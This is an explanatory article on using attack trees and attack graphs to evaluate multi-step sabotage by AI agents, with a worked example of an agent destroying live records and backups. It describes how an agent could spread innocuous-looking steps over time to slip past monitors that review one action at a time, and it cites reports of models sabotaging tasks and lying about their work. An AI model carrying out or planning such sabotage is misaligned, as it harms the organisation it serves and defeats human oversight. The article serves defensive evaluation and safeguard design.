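# Attack trees for evaluating multi-step sabotage by AI agents

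## What is an attack tree, and why use one to test for AI sabotage?

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways someone could cause a harmful outcome. The outcome goes at the top. Below it, the analyst writes the steps that would lead to it, then breaks those into smaller steps until each is simple enough to assess on its own. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, counted more than 30 methods of this general kind, with uses ranging from voting systems to industrial control systems. Attack trees could also help test AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision. The worry is that an agent with goals its owners never intended could do serious damage through steps that each look harmless.

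Sabotage here means action by an AI agent that deliberately damages the work, systems or interests of those it works for. An honest mistake that does the same damage is not sabotage, though the victim may be unable to tell the difference. A monitor is a person or program that reviews an agent's actions and can raise an alarm. A control evaluation tests whether safeguards, including monitors, would still prevent harm if the AI model were trying to defeat them. Evaluators assume the model has bad intentions without having to prove it, but to test the safeguards they need some account of what the model might try.

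Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) explains the parts of a tree with the example of a safe. The goal at the top is to open the safe. A burglar could pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be installed badly so that it is easy to open later. These alternatives meet in an OR gate, which needs at least one of the nodes below it to succeed. An AND gate needs all the nodes below it to succeed. For instance, to learn the combination by eavesdropping, the burglar must listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it. A leaf is a step at the bottom of the tree that the analyst does not break down further.

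In the mathematical treatment of attack trees, a minimal attack is a set of leaves that is enough to cause the harmful outcome, but would not be if any leaf were removed. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives the example of a thief who wants a PIN code. The thief can either steal the notebook that contains it or both intercept transactions and exploit weak encryption. Stealing the notebook is a minimal attack, and so is the pair of technical steps. Doing all three also works, but it is not minimal, because the notebook would have been enough. In a tree built only from AND and OR gates, extra steps never make a successful attack fail, so the list of minimal attacks describes the whole tree.

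### From fault trees to attack trees

Engineers first drew such trees to analyze accidents. According to Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, an undated guide for aircraft designers, Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived the fault tree in 1962, and Boeing then applied it to the Minuteman nuclear missile. In its *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from about 1963, Boeing planned to find the probability of an inadvertent or faulty launch, identify the failures that contributed too much to it, and recommend corrections.

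The aircraft guide already contains the idea that matters most for sabotage, which is that a series of what Boeing called "little things", each fairly improbable, may trigger a larger event. A failed antiskid unit, a slippery runway and a severe crosswind can together send a landing aircraft off the runway, and a failed engine can then stop the pilot from correcting its course. The antiskid failure would look minor to an inspector who examined only that unit.

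In the 1990s, researchers began using trees to analyze attacks as well as accidents. Kordy and colleagues trace this to Weiss, who proposed "threat logic trees" in 1991, and Amoroso, who wrote about threat trees in 1994. They find the name "attack trees" first in *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology*, a 1998 paper by Salter, Saydjari, Schneier and colleagues, although a patent that Schneier filed in December 1996 also uses it. People usually cite Schneier's 1999 article in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*.

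Attack trees use the same gates as fault trees, but their leaves come true for a different reason. In its missile plan, Boeing assumed that failures occur at random, but burglars do not act at random. Salter and colleagues therefore described adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance for risk, and considered countermeasures only for attacks within the adversaries' means and objectives. For an AI agent working inside a company, access stands out among these because the company itself has granted it.

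### The lost records

Suppose a company keeps its customer records in a live database, copies them every night to a backup, and lets an AI agent do much of the maintenance. The harmful outcome is the permanent loss of the records. The tree has four leaves:

- **Permanent loss of the records** (AND gate)
  - Deletion of the live records (OR gate)
    - an over-broad clean-up job
    - a faulty migration
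  - No usable backup (OR gate)
    - shortened retention
    - unnoticed backup failures

Boeing's rule for choosing gates is that an event goes under an OR gate if it would cause the next higher event by itself. Otherwise, the analyst works out what is necessary and sufficient and uses an AND gate. Deletion alone does not cause permanent loss, because the company can restore a copy, and neither does a missing backup, as long as the live records survive. The top gate is therefore an AND, and the tree has four minimal attacks, each of which pairs one way of deleting the records with one way of having no backup.

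Every leaf can happen in the course of ordinary work. Companies run clean-up jobs to save storage or meet privacy rules, and a filter that is slightly too wide will delete records that should have been kept. A migration moves data from one system to another, and a wrong setting can drop or overwrite some of it. An administrator might cut retention, the time a company keeps its old backups, from ninety days to seven to save money. Backup programs sometimes fail, and the warnings may go to a mailbox that nobody reads.

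The retention leaf depends on timing, because a shorter retention period destroys the last good copy only if nobody notices the deletion before that copy expires. A plain AND gate does not represent timing. This is one reason analysts also use attack graphs, which trace how actions move a system from one state to another.

Something close to this happened at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) recounts that an engineer trying to repair a standby database wiped the main one by mistake. About 300 GB had gone by the time the engineer noticed and stopped. The staff then found that there were no daily backups. The backup program had been failing because it was an older version than the database, and the e-mails reporting the errors had been rejected by the receiving mail server. The company restored the data from a copy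 that an engineer had made about six hours earlier to prepare a load test. The alternative was an automatic copy for the test environment, which was almost 24 hours old. GitLab permanently lost the last six hours of database changes, which it estimated affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

The backup failure in this incident exactly matches the leaf for unnoticed failures. The deletion fits less well. Running a command on the wrong server resembles an over-broad clean-up, but strictly it is another way to delete live records, and the tree above leaves it out. Nobody at GitLab meant any harm, but the route to the loss would have been the same for a saboteur, so accident reports are a useful source of branches for a tree about sabotage.

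Suppose a monitor reviews the agent's actions one at a time. In March it reviews a request to keep backups for seven days, and in April a clean-up job with a rather wide filter. Both resemble many legitimate requests. The clean-up job is a nuisance if a good backup exists and a disaster if none does, but a monitor that sees only the job cannot tell which is the case. A stricter monitor would not solve this, because it would still have to either stop all such jobs, which would halt maintenance, or pass them all, including the one that destroys the records.

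A careful administrator would ask about backups before approving a large deletion, and so already has the tree in mind. Drawing the tree helps when different people approve the two halves of the attack weeks apart, or when the monitor is a program that receives only the current action. It helps much less against sabotage that takes one obvious step, because a reviewer of single actions has a fair chance of catching it.

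### The agent as an insider

Organisations have long faced this problem with their own staff. Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman et al., 2021) defines an insider as someone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's critical assets. An insider's job may come with the combination to the lock that the burglar in Schneier's tree has to get past. One of the guide's cases closely resembles the example of the lost records. An administrative assistant saw a newspaper advertisement for what looked like her own position, went into the office on a Sunday night and deleted the company's data. On Monday the owner found that there were no backups, which meant that one condition of the AND gate had been met before she arrived.

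Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that AI models now pose an insider risk too. They define insider risk as authorised access combined with actions that can do damage, whether or not anyone intends it. Models already have authorised access, since they run on classified US military networks. The memo also cites experiments in which models sabotaged tasks, lied about what they had done or tried to obtain restricted tools. It calls the resulting risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human insiders and recommends adapting established measures, such as continuous monitoring.

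Some of those measures carry over. Gardner and colleagues advise organisations to combine records from many sources. For example, an employee's account may be in use at an office computer while the door records show that the employee is not in the building, though neither record would look suspicious on its own. They also recommend that no one person perform both backup and restore functions. Applying the same principle to the lost-records tree would mean separating the right to delete live records from the right to change backup settings. An agent that holds both rights can carry out a minimal attack alone, while an agent with only one needs a second party or a lapse by someone else.

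But models differ from employees in ways that affect how a tester should use the tree. A company may run many copies of one model. Separation of duties works among people because two employees seldom both want to do harm, and they would have to take the risk of asking each other. If one copy of a model looks after the database and another looks after the backups, any flaw in the first is probably also in the second, and the two might work toward the same goal without communicating. Their different instructions may make them behave differently, but a tester cannot count on that. One advantage of copies is that a company can put a model through the same situation a thousand times before giving it any access, which it cannot do with a new employee.

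An AI agent could also act faster than a human insider. Gardner and colleagues describe an administrator who feared a layoff and planted a logic bomb, code that destroys data when a set condition is met. A colleague found it fourteen months later, in time to disarm it. An agent with the right permissions could shorten the retention period and run the clean-up job within minutes of each other, so a weekly log review would come too late to stop the deletion.

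Motives are even harder to detect in AI models. The saboteurs in the Carnegie Mellon cases had often lost a job, expected to lose one or quarrelled with a manager, so the guide recommends that personnel departments tell security staff about resignations and reprimands. An AI model has no comparable warning signs, and it may have no motive to detect. Pistillo and colleagues caution that misbehaviour in adversarial experiments may not carry over to deployment. The guide draws on more than 3,000 insider incidents, while most of the memo's evidence of misbehaviour by models comes from research settings. The base rate of sabotage, its share of all monitored activity, is therefore far less certain for AI agents than for employees.

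### Listing paths, estimating risk and guiding monitoring

An analyst can use a tree to list the paths to a harmful outcome, estimate how likely that outcome is, or decide what a monitor should watch. A tree that is useful for one of these purposes may not be useful for the others.

An analyst can list paths using only logic and imagination. The four pairs in the lost-records tree follow from its gates, and a tester could stage each one in a copy of the company's systems. But the list omits any path that depends on a missing leaf. Schneier advised passing a draft to other people, over several months if necessary, and still conceded that the analyst might have forgotten an attack. The lost-records tree lacks a leaf for an event that occurred in the GitLab accident.

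To estimate risk, the analyst also needs numbers for the leaves. Kordy and colleagues note that simple quantities such as cost or time can be calculated from the leaves upwards, while probabilities require either different methods or further assumptions, such as that all the leaves are independent. Boeing could get values for aircraft parts from laboratory tests and operating histories, but found that putting numbers on human performance was "a slow and sometimes painful process". No operating history records how often an AI agent shortens a retention period in order to do harm, so even a tree that lists every path correctly can yield a worthless probability.

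How well monitoring works depends on whether a step leaves a trace that someone receives in time, and on how often legitimate work leaves the same trace. GitLab's backup program reported its errors, but the reports never reached anyone. A clean-up job is easy to see, but it is a poor warning sign by itself because such jobs run all the time. A more useful alarm would go off whenever a large deletion is requested and the last successful backup is more than a day old. The company could set this up without estimating any probabilities.

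## How is a result calculated from an attack tree?

An analyst gives each leaf of the attack tree a value, such as a cost or a probability, and combines the values gate by gate until one result remains at the top. The arithmetic is easy, but the result depends heavily on the rule used at each gate. For the lost-records tree, three plausible rules give 0.104, 0.06 and 0.2 from the same four probabilities.

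### The formal definition

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues define an attack tree by a finite set of nodes, a type for each node (leaf, AND gate or OR gate) and a list of each node's children, which are the nodes directly below it. Exactly one node, the root, has no parent, and it represents the harmful outcome. No chain of children may lead back to its starting point. A node may have two parents, so an attack tree is not always a tree in the mathematical sense. Shared nodes make the calculations much harder.

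An attack is any set of leaves, whether or not it works. The structure function f determines whether an attack A succeeds at a node v, with 1 for success and 0 for failure:

- If v is a leaf, f(v, A) = 1 when A contains v.
- If v is an OR gate, f(v, A) = 1 when at least one child of v has the value 1.
- If v is an AND gate, f(v, A) = 1 when every child of v has the value 1.

An attack is successful if the root has the value 1.

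In the lost-records tree, let c stand for the clean-up job, m for the migration, r for shortened retention and u for unnoticed backup failures. These four leaves make 16 possible attacks. An attack succeeds if it satisfies (c or m) and (r or u). Nine of the 16 succeed, because the attacker can use c, m or both, together with r, u or both. Multiplying out the brackets gives (c and r) or (c and u) or (m and r) or (m and u). These are the tree's four minimal attacks, meaning that each fails if either of its leaves is removed.

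In *Foundations of Attack Trees*, Mauw and Oostdijk (2005) supplied the formal meaning that Schneier's version lacked. They treated a tree as only the collection of attacks it describes, and the grouping of leaves under intermediate nodes as a by-product of how the analyst worked. Two trees that describe the same attacks are equivalent, even if one groups the leaves by computer system and the other by department. Analysts can therefore arrange a tree to suit its readers, but the definition doesn't help them break down a goal. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) lists this lack of guidance as one of four shortcomings of the method.

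### Working from the leaves to the top

Mauw and Oostdijk's calculation uses two operations, one for OR gates and one for AND gates. The analyst starts with the leaves and works upwards, calculating each node's value from its children's values. Mauw and Oostdijk gave the operations for cost and skill, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also list the operations for time and probability.

| Measure | At an OR gate, take | At an AND gate, take |
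|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cheapest attack | the lowest value | the sum |
| Time of the fastest attack, one step after another | the lowest value | the sum |
| Time of the fastest attack, steps side by side | the lowest value | the highest value |
| Lowest skill that suffices | the lowest value | the highest value |
| Probability of the likeliest attack | the highest value | the product |

At an OR gate, the attacker can pick the best alternative. At an AND gate, the attacker needs every child, so the children's costs are summed, while the skill required is that of the hardest step.

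A burglar's costs include tools and bribes. An AI agent that already has access may pay little for any step, and a more useful cost in its case is the attention that the step attracts. Suppose the company scores attention in points, time in days and skill from 1 to 10, with these invented values:

| Node | Attention | Days | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-broad clean-up job | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Faulty migration | 2 | 5 | 6 |
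| Shortened retention | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Unnoticed backup failures | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Deletion of the live records (OR) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| No usable backup (OR) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Permanent loss of the records (AND) | 3 | 3, or 2 side by side | 3 |

The figures in the bottom row come from different attacks. The attack that attracts 3 points of attention combines the migration with the backup failures, and it takes nine days if the agent does them one after the other. The three-day attack combines the clean-up job with shortened retention and attracts 11 points. A company that read the row as a description of its most dangerous attacker would prepare for an attack that is not in the tree.

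The method works only if the AND operation distributes over the OR operation. For cost, this means a + min(b, c) = min(a + b, a + c), so adding a cost before choosing the cheaper option gives the same total as adding it afterwards. Without this property, two equivalent trees can give different results.

Mauw and Oostdijk's counterexample is the cost of defending against every attack. A defender can stop an attack that needs several steps by blocking only the cheapest one, so an AND gate takes the lowest value. Where the attacker has alternatives, the defender must block them all, so an OR gate takes the sum. Suppose blocking the clean-up job costs 3, the migration 4, the retention change 5 and the backup failures 6. The two branches of the lost-records tree then cost 7 and 11, so the result at the top is 7. An equivalent tree that lists the four minimal attacks gives 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 14, because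 it counts the same blocks more than once. The right answer is 7, since blocking both ways of deleting the records stops all four attacks, but the calculation reached it only because of how the tree happened to be drawn. A reliable method would look for the cheapest set of leaves that includes at least one from every minimal attack.

### Three results from the same probabilities

Each leaf now gets a probability of success, which is the chance that the step works if the agent tries it. These probabilities, which are also invented, are 0.2 for the clean-up job, 0.1 for the migration, 0.3 for shortened retention and 0.1 for unnoticed backup failures.

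Suppose first that the agent tries all four steps and that each succeeds independently. An OR gate fails only if all its children fail, so the probability of deletion is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28, and the probability that there is no usable backup is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 0.37. The attack succeeds only if both happen, which has a probability of 0.28 × 0.37, or about 0.104. If a common cause made the steps succeed together, the analyst could not just multiply their probabilities.

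Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues call this the total attack probability. In principle, it is calculated by adding up, for each of the nine successful attacks, the probability that exactly its leaves succeed and all others fail. The four minimal attacks have probabilities of 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, but they overlap. Two of them, for example, include the clean-up job. Adding their probabilities therefore gives a total that is too high (0.12), as does combining them as if they were independent (about 0.115).

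Mauw and Oostdijk thought "all reasonable attributes encountered in practice" met their conditions. The total attack probability does not meet them, although it is probably the number most people would expect from a risk analysis. An analyst can still calculate it gate by gate, as above, as long as no two branches share a node.

If the agent instead commits to a single minimal attack of two steps, its best choice is the clean-up job with shortened retention, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The calculation takes the highest value at each OR gate and multiplies these values at the AND gate.

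The first figure is the probability that the company loses its records if the agent tries everything, and the second is the probability that the agent's best single plan succeeds. The first suits accident analysis, where nobody chooses which parts will fail. A saboteur has a reason to make fewer attempts, because each one is another chance of being noticed. The size of the difference between the two figures depends on the tree. In the PIN-code example, stealing the notebook has a probability of 0.07, while the alternative requires two technical steps with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01. The notebook is so much more likely to work that trying everything raises the probability of success only from 0.07 to about 0.079. In the lost-records tree, trying everything raises it by more than 70 percent.

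Another rule takes the highest value at each OR gate and the lowest at the AND gate. The deletion branch gets 0.2, the backup branch gets 0.3, and the result is 0.2. MATRA, a risk model for AI agents, uses this rule. The result is a score for ranking scenarios by their least likely necessary part, not the probability that the whole attack succeeds. Here, 0.2 is the chance that the clean-up job works, which alone causes no permanent loss as long as there is a backup.

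The score does not change with the number of steps. A plan with ten independent steps, each with a probability of 0.2, would also score 0.2, although its chance of success is about one in ten million. The score therefore seriously overstates the chance of success for sabotage that depends on a long series of small steps. A company may still find it good enough for deciding which of several similar scenarios to examine first. But the score is not suitable for estimating expected loss, because multiplying it by the value of the records would give a figure almost twice as high as the first calculation implies.

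### Trade-offs between measures

An agent that wants to succeed without attracting attention has two aims, and no single attack may be best for both. The lost-records tree offers these choices:

| Minimal attack | Probability of success | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up job and shortened retention | 0.06 | 11 |
| Migration and shortened retention | 0.03 | 7 |
| Clean-up job and backup failures | 0.02 | 7 |
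| Migration and backup failures | 0.01 | 3 |

The clean-up job with backup failures is a poor choice, because the migration with shortened retention attracts the same attention and is more likely to succeed. The other three attacks form a Pareto front, meaning that switching from one to another improves one measure but worsens another. Which of the three an agent would choose depends on how much it minds being caught, which the tree does not include.

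Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that the bottom-up method can find the whole front in one pass. Each node passes up a set of options instead of a single value. An OR gate pools the options of its children, an AND gate combines them in every possible way, and both discard any option that another one beats. In the lost-records tree, each OR gate passes up two options, and the AND gate combines them into four and discards one. A similar method produces a list of the few attacks that score best on a single measure. Either result is more useful for choosing tests than the single best attack, since safeguards that stop the most likely attack may do nothing against the least noticeable one.

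### Steps that must happen in order

A sequential AND gate, usually written SAND, requires all its children to succeed from left to right, each finishing before the next begins. A plain AND gate does not specify an order. The order does not affect cost or skill, so an analyst calculating either can replace every SAND gate with an AND gate. It does affect time, because steps that could otherwise run side by side have to wait for one another.

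The attack that combines the migration with shortened retention has three steps. The migration takes five days and drops the records at the end, the retention change takes two days, and the last good backup expires seven days after the records disappear. If an analyst puts all three under an AND gate and assumes that they run in parallel, the calculated time is seven days, the length of the longest step. But the backup's seven days start only when the live records are gone. A better tree joins the migration and the retention change with an AND gate, then uses a SAND gate to put the expiry after them. The first part takes five days and the second takes seven, so the company has twelve days to notice and restore the data. A review on the tenth day would still be in time, but an analyst using the simpler tree would conclude that it was too late.

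Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues describe such attacks by adding an order to the set of leaves. a ≺ b means that step a must be complete before step b starts, and steps with no such relation can happen in either order or at the same time. The bottom-up calculation uses a third operation for SAND gates, which is addition when calculating time.

The definition used by Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues excludes some attacks that would work. It requires every leaf below the first child of a SAND gate to finish before any leaf below the second child begins. Suppose an analyst draws "deletion of the live records" first and "disappearance of the backups" second, and breaks the second down into shortened retention and the expiry of the last copy. The definition then rules out an attack in which an agent shortens retention in March and deletes the records in April, even though this would destroy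 the data just as well. A tester who stages only the sequences that a tree permits may therefore miss a workable attack. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a more flexible kind of ordering as future research.

According to *Attack tree metrics are operad algebras* (2024), researchers use several slightly conflicting definitions for trees with SAND gates, and these lead to different results.

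### When two branches share a leaf

*A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives the example of an intruder who must pass a turnstile and then a locked door to reach an office. At the turnstile, the intruder can distract the guard for $30 or use a forged badge that costs $100. At the door, the intruder can follow an employee in for $80 or use a forged badge. The bottom-up method takes the cheaper option at each point and adds $30 to $80, for a total of $110. But if one badge opens both, the intruder can reach the office for $100.

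The mistake comes from treating the two branches separately. The badge seems too expensive at both the turnstile and the door because the calculation doesn't account for the intruder having to pay for it only once. Mauw and Oostdijk's definition allows a step to occur more than once in an attack, so the badge's cost is counted twice. That would be correct if the turnstile and the door needed different badges, so the tree's author has to specify whether they do.

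The bottom-up method can underestimate a sabotage risk when two gates share a leaf. Suppose the company keeps its database and its backups in the same cloud account. Closing the account would destroy both, so that leaf belongs under both OR gates. If the leaf has a probability of 0.1, the method gives 0.352 for deletion and 0.433 for the loss of the backups, and multiplies them to get about 0.152. The correct probability is about 0.193, because the closure succeeds with probability 0.1, and in the remaining 0.9 of cases the other four leaves still have a 0.104 chance of destroying both. For the best single plan, the method still gives 0.06, although the best plan is now to close the account, which has a probability of 0.1.

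The ranking score, which takes the highest value at OR gates and the lowest at AND gates, remains 0.2, which is correct under that rule. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that the bottom-up method handles shared nodes correctly if two conditions hold. Combining a value with itself must leave it unchanged, so that counting a leaf twice doesn't affect the result, and adding unnecessary steps must never make an attack look better. The rules for skill and for the time of parallel steps also meet both conditions, but those for cost and probability do not.

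Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg correct the office calculation by recording more about each part of the tree. They list the lowest cost of passing neither the turnstile nor the door ($0), only the turnstile ($30), only the door ($80) and both ($100), rather than a single cost for each. The result at the top gate is the cost of passing both. But the list doubles in length with each additional branch that the analyst has to consider together, so two branches need four entries and ten need 1,024.

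### How much work the calculation takes

If no nodes are shared, the bottom-up method visits each node once, so the calculation is quick even for a very large tree. Listing the minimal attacks can take far longer. A tree with twenty necessary conditions, each of which the attacker can meet in two ways, has only 61 nodes but more than a million minimal attacks. That is too many for a tester to stage, but an analyst could calculate the cost of the cheapest one by hand in a few minutes.

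Shared nodes make the calculation hard. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that finding a successful attack with the fewest possible leaves is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to keep computing time manageable as trees grow. They describe this as the problem of finding a minimal attack, but it is easy to find an attack that is minimal in the sense that it would fail without any one of its leaves. An analyst can start with all the leaves and remove them one at a time, putting a leaf back whenever the attack would fail without it. The resulting attack may still be much larger than the smallest one.

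The proof relies on the satisfiability problem, a puzzle in which one must find yes-or-no answers to a set of questions that meet a list of conditions. One can turn such a puzzle into an attack tree by giving each question two leaves, "yes" and "no", under an OR gate. Each condition becomes another OR gate over the answers that would satisfy it, and an AND gate at the top joins all the OR gates. A successful attack needs at least one leaf for every question. It can succeed with exactly one for each only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could always find the smallest attack quickly could also solve these puzzles quickly.

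In practice, analysts can often get round the difficulty with a binary decision diagram. This is a chart of yes-or-no questions about the leaves, asked one at a time, in which routes that lead to the same remaining questions merge. For the original lost-records tree, the chart works like this:

1. Did the clean-up job succeed? If so, go to question 3.
2. Did the migration succeed? If not, the attack fails.
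3. Did the retention change succeed? If so, the records are lost.
4. Did the backup failures go unnoticed? If so, the records are lost, and if not, the attack fails.

Four questions cover all 16 combinations, and the analyst works backwards through them to get the total probability. At question 4, the chance of losing the records is 0.1. At question 3 it is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and at question 2 it is 0.1 × 0.37 = 0.037. At question 1 it is 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8 × 0.037, or about 0.104, as before. The shared cloud account adds a question at the start about whether the closure succeeded. If it did, the records are lost, and if not, the other four questions follow. This gives the correct 0.193 because the question about the account appears only once in the chart, however many branches of the attack tree contain the account.

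The same chart works for cost, with a different rule. At each question, the analyst compares the cheapest way to succeed without the leaf to the cheapest way with it, including the leaf's own cost. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues showed that this method works for a broad family of measures. It needs a definite value for each leaf, or at least a lower and upper limit. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) reports that the method fails for fuzzy values, which express vague estimates as degrees of plausibility.

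Decision diagrams are often small, but in the worst case they grow exponentially with the number of leaves. Their size depends heavily on the order of the questions. For the tree with twenty conditions, a diagram that deals with one condition at a time needs 40 questions. A diagram that covers the first alternative for all twenty conditions before turning to the second alternatives needs more than two million, because it has to keep track of which conditions are still unmet. Finding the best order is itself NP-hard, so programs use rules of thumb.

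Splitting the tree also simplifies the calculation. If one part connects to the rest through only one node, an analyst can calculate that part separately and replace it with a single leaf that has the resulting value. Only the parts where branches share steps then need the harder calculation.

Trees that have both shared nodes and SAND gates are harder still, because an ordinary decision diagram does not record the order of events. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021) named an efficient general method for such trees as an open problem, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues still listed it as open in 2022. *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2021) solves part of the problem. It calculates the minimum attack time by translating the tree into linear equations and inequalities,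 which standard optimisation software can solve. Other methods exist for cost and probability, but they use general-purpose techniques that need a great deal of computing.

The general problem still appears to be open. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's framework, published in November 2025, covers only trees without SAND gates, although they expect it to extend to trees that have them. This is a minor obstacle for the lost-records tree. Cost and skill do not depend on the order of the steps, so a decision diagram can handle them once AND gates have replaced the SAND gates. The 2021 method covers the time the company has to notice an attack.

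## What if the steps depend on one another?

The figures of 0.06 for the best single plan and 0.104 for the whole lost-records tree both assume that the steps succeed or fail independently. Suppose the agent needs approval for both the clean-up job and the retention change, and both requests go to whoever is on duty that week. Half the time, this is a careless approver who barely reads them. With this approver, the clean-up job succeeds with probability 0.4 and the retention change with probability 0.6. With anyone else, both fail. Over many weeks, the two steps still succeed 20 and 30 percent of the time, so an analyst who studied each one separately would find nothing to correct.

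But the steps now tend to succeed in the same weeks. The probability that both do is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12, twice the earlier figure. For the whole tree, the analyst calculates the two kinds of week separately:

- With the careless approver on duty, the probability of deletion is 1 − (0.6 × 0.9) = 0.46, and the probability that there is no usable backup is 1 − (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.64. The company loses its records with probability 0.46 × 0.64, or about 0.294.
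- With anyone else on duty, only the migration and the backup failures can work, and the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The average of the two is about 0.152, almost half as much again as 0.104.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. If the clean-up job got through, the careless approver must have been on duty, so the retention change has a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.3. Multiplying always gives the right answer if the later step's probability is conditional on the earlier step, as in 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Two steps are independent if this conditional probability is the same as the later step's overall probability.

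Dependence can also help the company. An approver who becomes suspicious after one odd request might never grant both, which would make the probability of the pair zero. At the other extreme, the retention change might succeed every time the clean-up job does, which would make it 0.2. If the other two steps remain independent, the result for the whole tree can be anywhere from 0.055 to 0.217. Better estimates of the separate probabilities would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about how the steps depend on one another.

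### Common causes

Engineers have long had the same problem with spare parts. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2014) defines common-cause failures as separate failures that can result from a single cause missing from the tree. If a component and its spare come from the same manufacturer, one defect can disable both. In the paper's extreme example, the two children of an AND gate are the same event, which has a probability of 0.1. The gate therefore also has a probability of 0.1, but an analyst who treated the children as independent would get 0.01.

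An overlooked common cause does the most damage at AND gates, because that is where a company has more than one line of defence. The company in the example believes it has two protections, the live database and the backups, but both are weak in the weeks when the careless approver is on duty.

Adding the cause to the tree solves this. A cause that can bring about each event on its own, like the closure of the shared cloud account, goes under an OR gate with the event's other causes. The careless approver only makes the steps possible, so "careless approver on duty" becomes a leaf with a probability of 0.5 under two AND gates, one with the clean-up job, now at 0.4, and the other with the retention change, now at 0.6. All the leaves are independent again, but two branches share one of them. The bottom-up method would count the 0.5 twice and return 0.104, whereas a decision diagram that begins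 with the approver gives the correct 0.152.

A quicker method is to give a gate some chance of succeeding even when too few of its children have. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that this makes the cause less explicit, which matters when the company wants to fix the problem. With the approver in the tree, an analyst can calculate that sending the two requests to different people, each independently careless half the time, would bring the risk back to 0.104. Replacing the careless approver with a careful one would reduce it to 0.01.

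Software cannot find common causes from the tree alone, because the tree does not include them. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a "quite informal" process in which experts search the minimal cut sets (the fault-tree name for minimal attacks) for parts that one cause could affect together. For the lost-records tree, an analyst could check whether both steps in each of the four pairs rely on the same person, account or program. The agent itself is another common cause, since an agent that can make one harmful request look routine can probably do the same with the next.

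### From trees to attack graphs

An attack tree shows which steps combine, but it leaves out how each step changes the system. An attack graph includes these changes. Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, define it as a compact representation of all paths through a system that end in a state where the intruder has reached the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. Part of the lost-records example could look like this:

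| Event | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retention change | Agent can change backup settings | Copies expire after seven days |
| Over-broad clean-up job | Live records exist and agent can run the job | Live records are gone |
| Expiry of the last good copy | Short retention and seven days without live records | No usable backup |
| Restoration by the company | Live records are gone and a usable copy exists | Live records exist again |

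The agent can shorten retention before or after it deletes the records, and both orders lead to the same loss unless the company restores the data in time. A sequential gate can rule out one of these orders, as it did under the definition that Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use. The graph needs no special rule, because the preconditions determine what can happen next.

Security teams used to draw attack graphs by hand. In *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and colleagues (2002) called this tedious, error-prone, and impractical for graphs with more than a hundred nodes. They instead used model checking, in which a program searches a model of the system for reachable states that break a stated rule. In the lost-records example, the rule might be that at least one good copy of the records always exists. Each way of reaching a state that breaks the rule is an attack,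 and together these attacks form the graph. Sheyner and colleagues tried their tool on a small network with a firewall and an intrusion detection system.

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of conditions. A system with ten true-or-false conditions can have 1,024 states, and one with thirty can have more than a billion. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen reported that the earlier tool ran into this problem on networks of moderate size. They proposed logical attack graphs, which have a node for each condition instead of one for each system state. Thirty conditions then need only thirty nodes, plus one for each action. Ou and colleagues built their generator on MulVAL, a program that analyses network security with logical rules, and found that the size of the graph is always polynomial in the size of the network, rather than exponential.

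Logical attack graphs closely resemble attack trees. An action needs all its preconditions, like an AND gate, and a condition needs only one of the actions that produce it, like an OR gate. Unlike attack trees, logical attack graphs can contain loops.

These graphs often rest on the assumption that a condition stays true once an attacker has achieved it. That assumption suits an intruder who steals a password that nobody changes, but it suits sabotage less well because a company can restore deleted records, reverse a setting or withdraw an agent's permissions. Suppose that half the time, an audit reverses the retention change before it does any harm. The probability that the clean-up job and the retention change together cause a loss then falls from 0.12 to 0.06, but an analyst who assumes the change stays in place would still get 0.12.

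This error is on the safe side if the analyst only wants a list of possible attacks. It is a serious flaw if the analyst is comparing safeguards, because the audit would appear to achieve nothing. The assumption can also produce attacks that would not work. For example, an agent that closes the shared cloud account probably loses its own access, so it could not carry out a later step that needs it.

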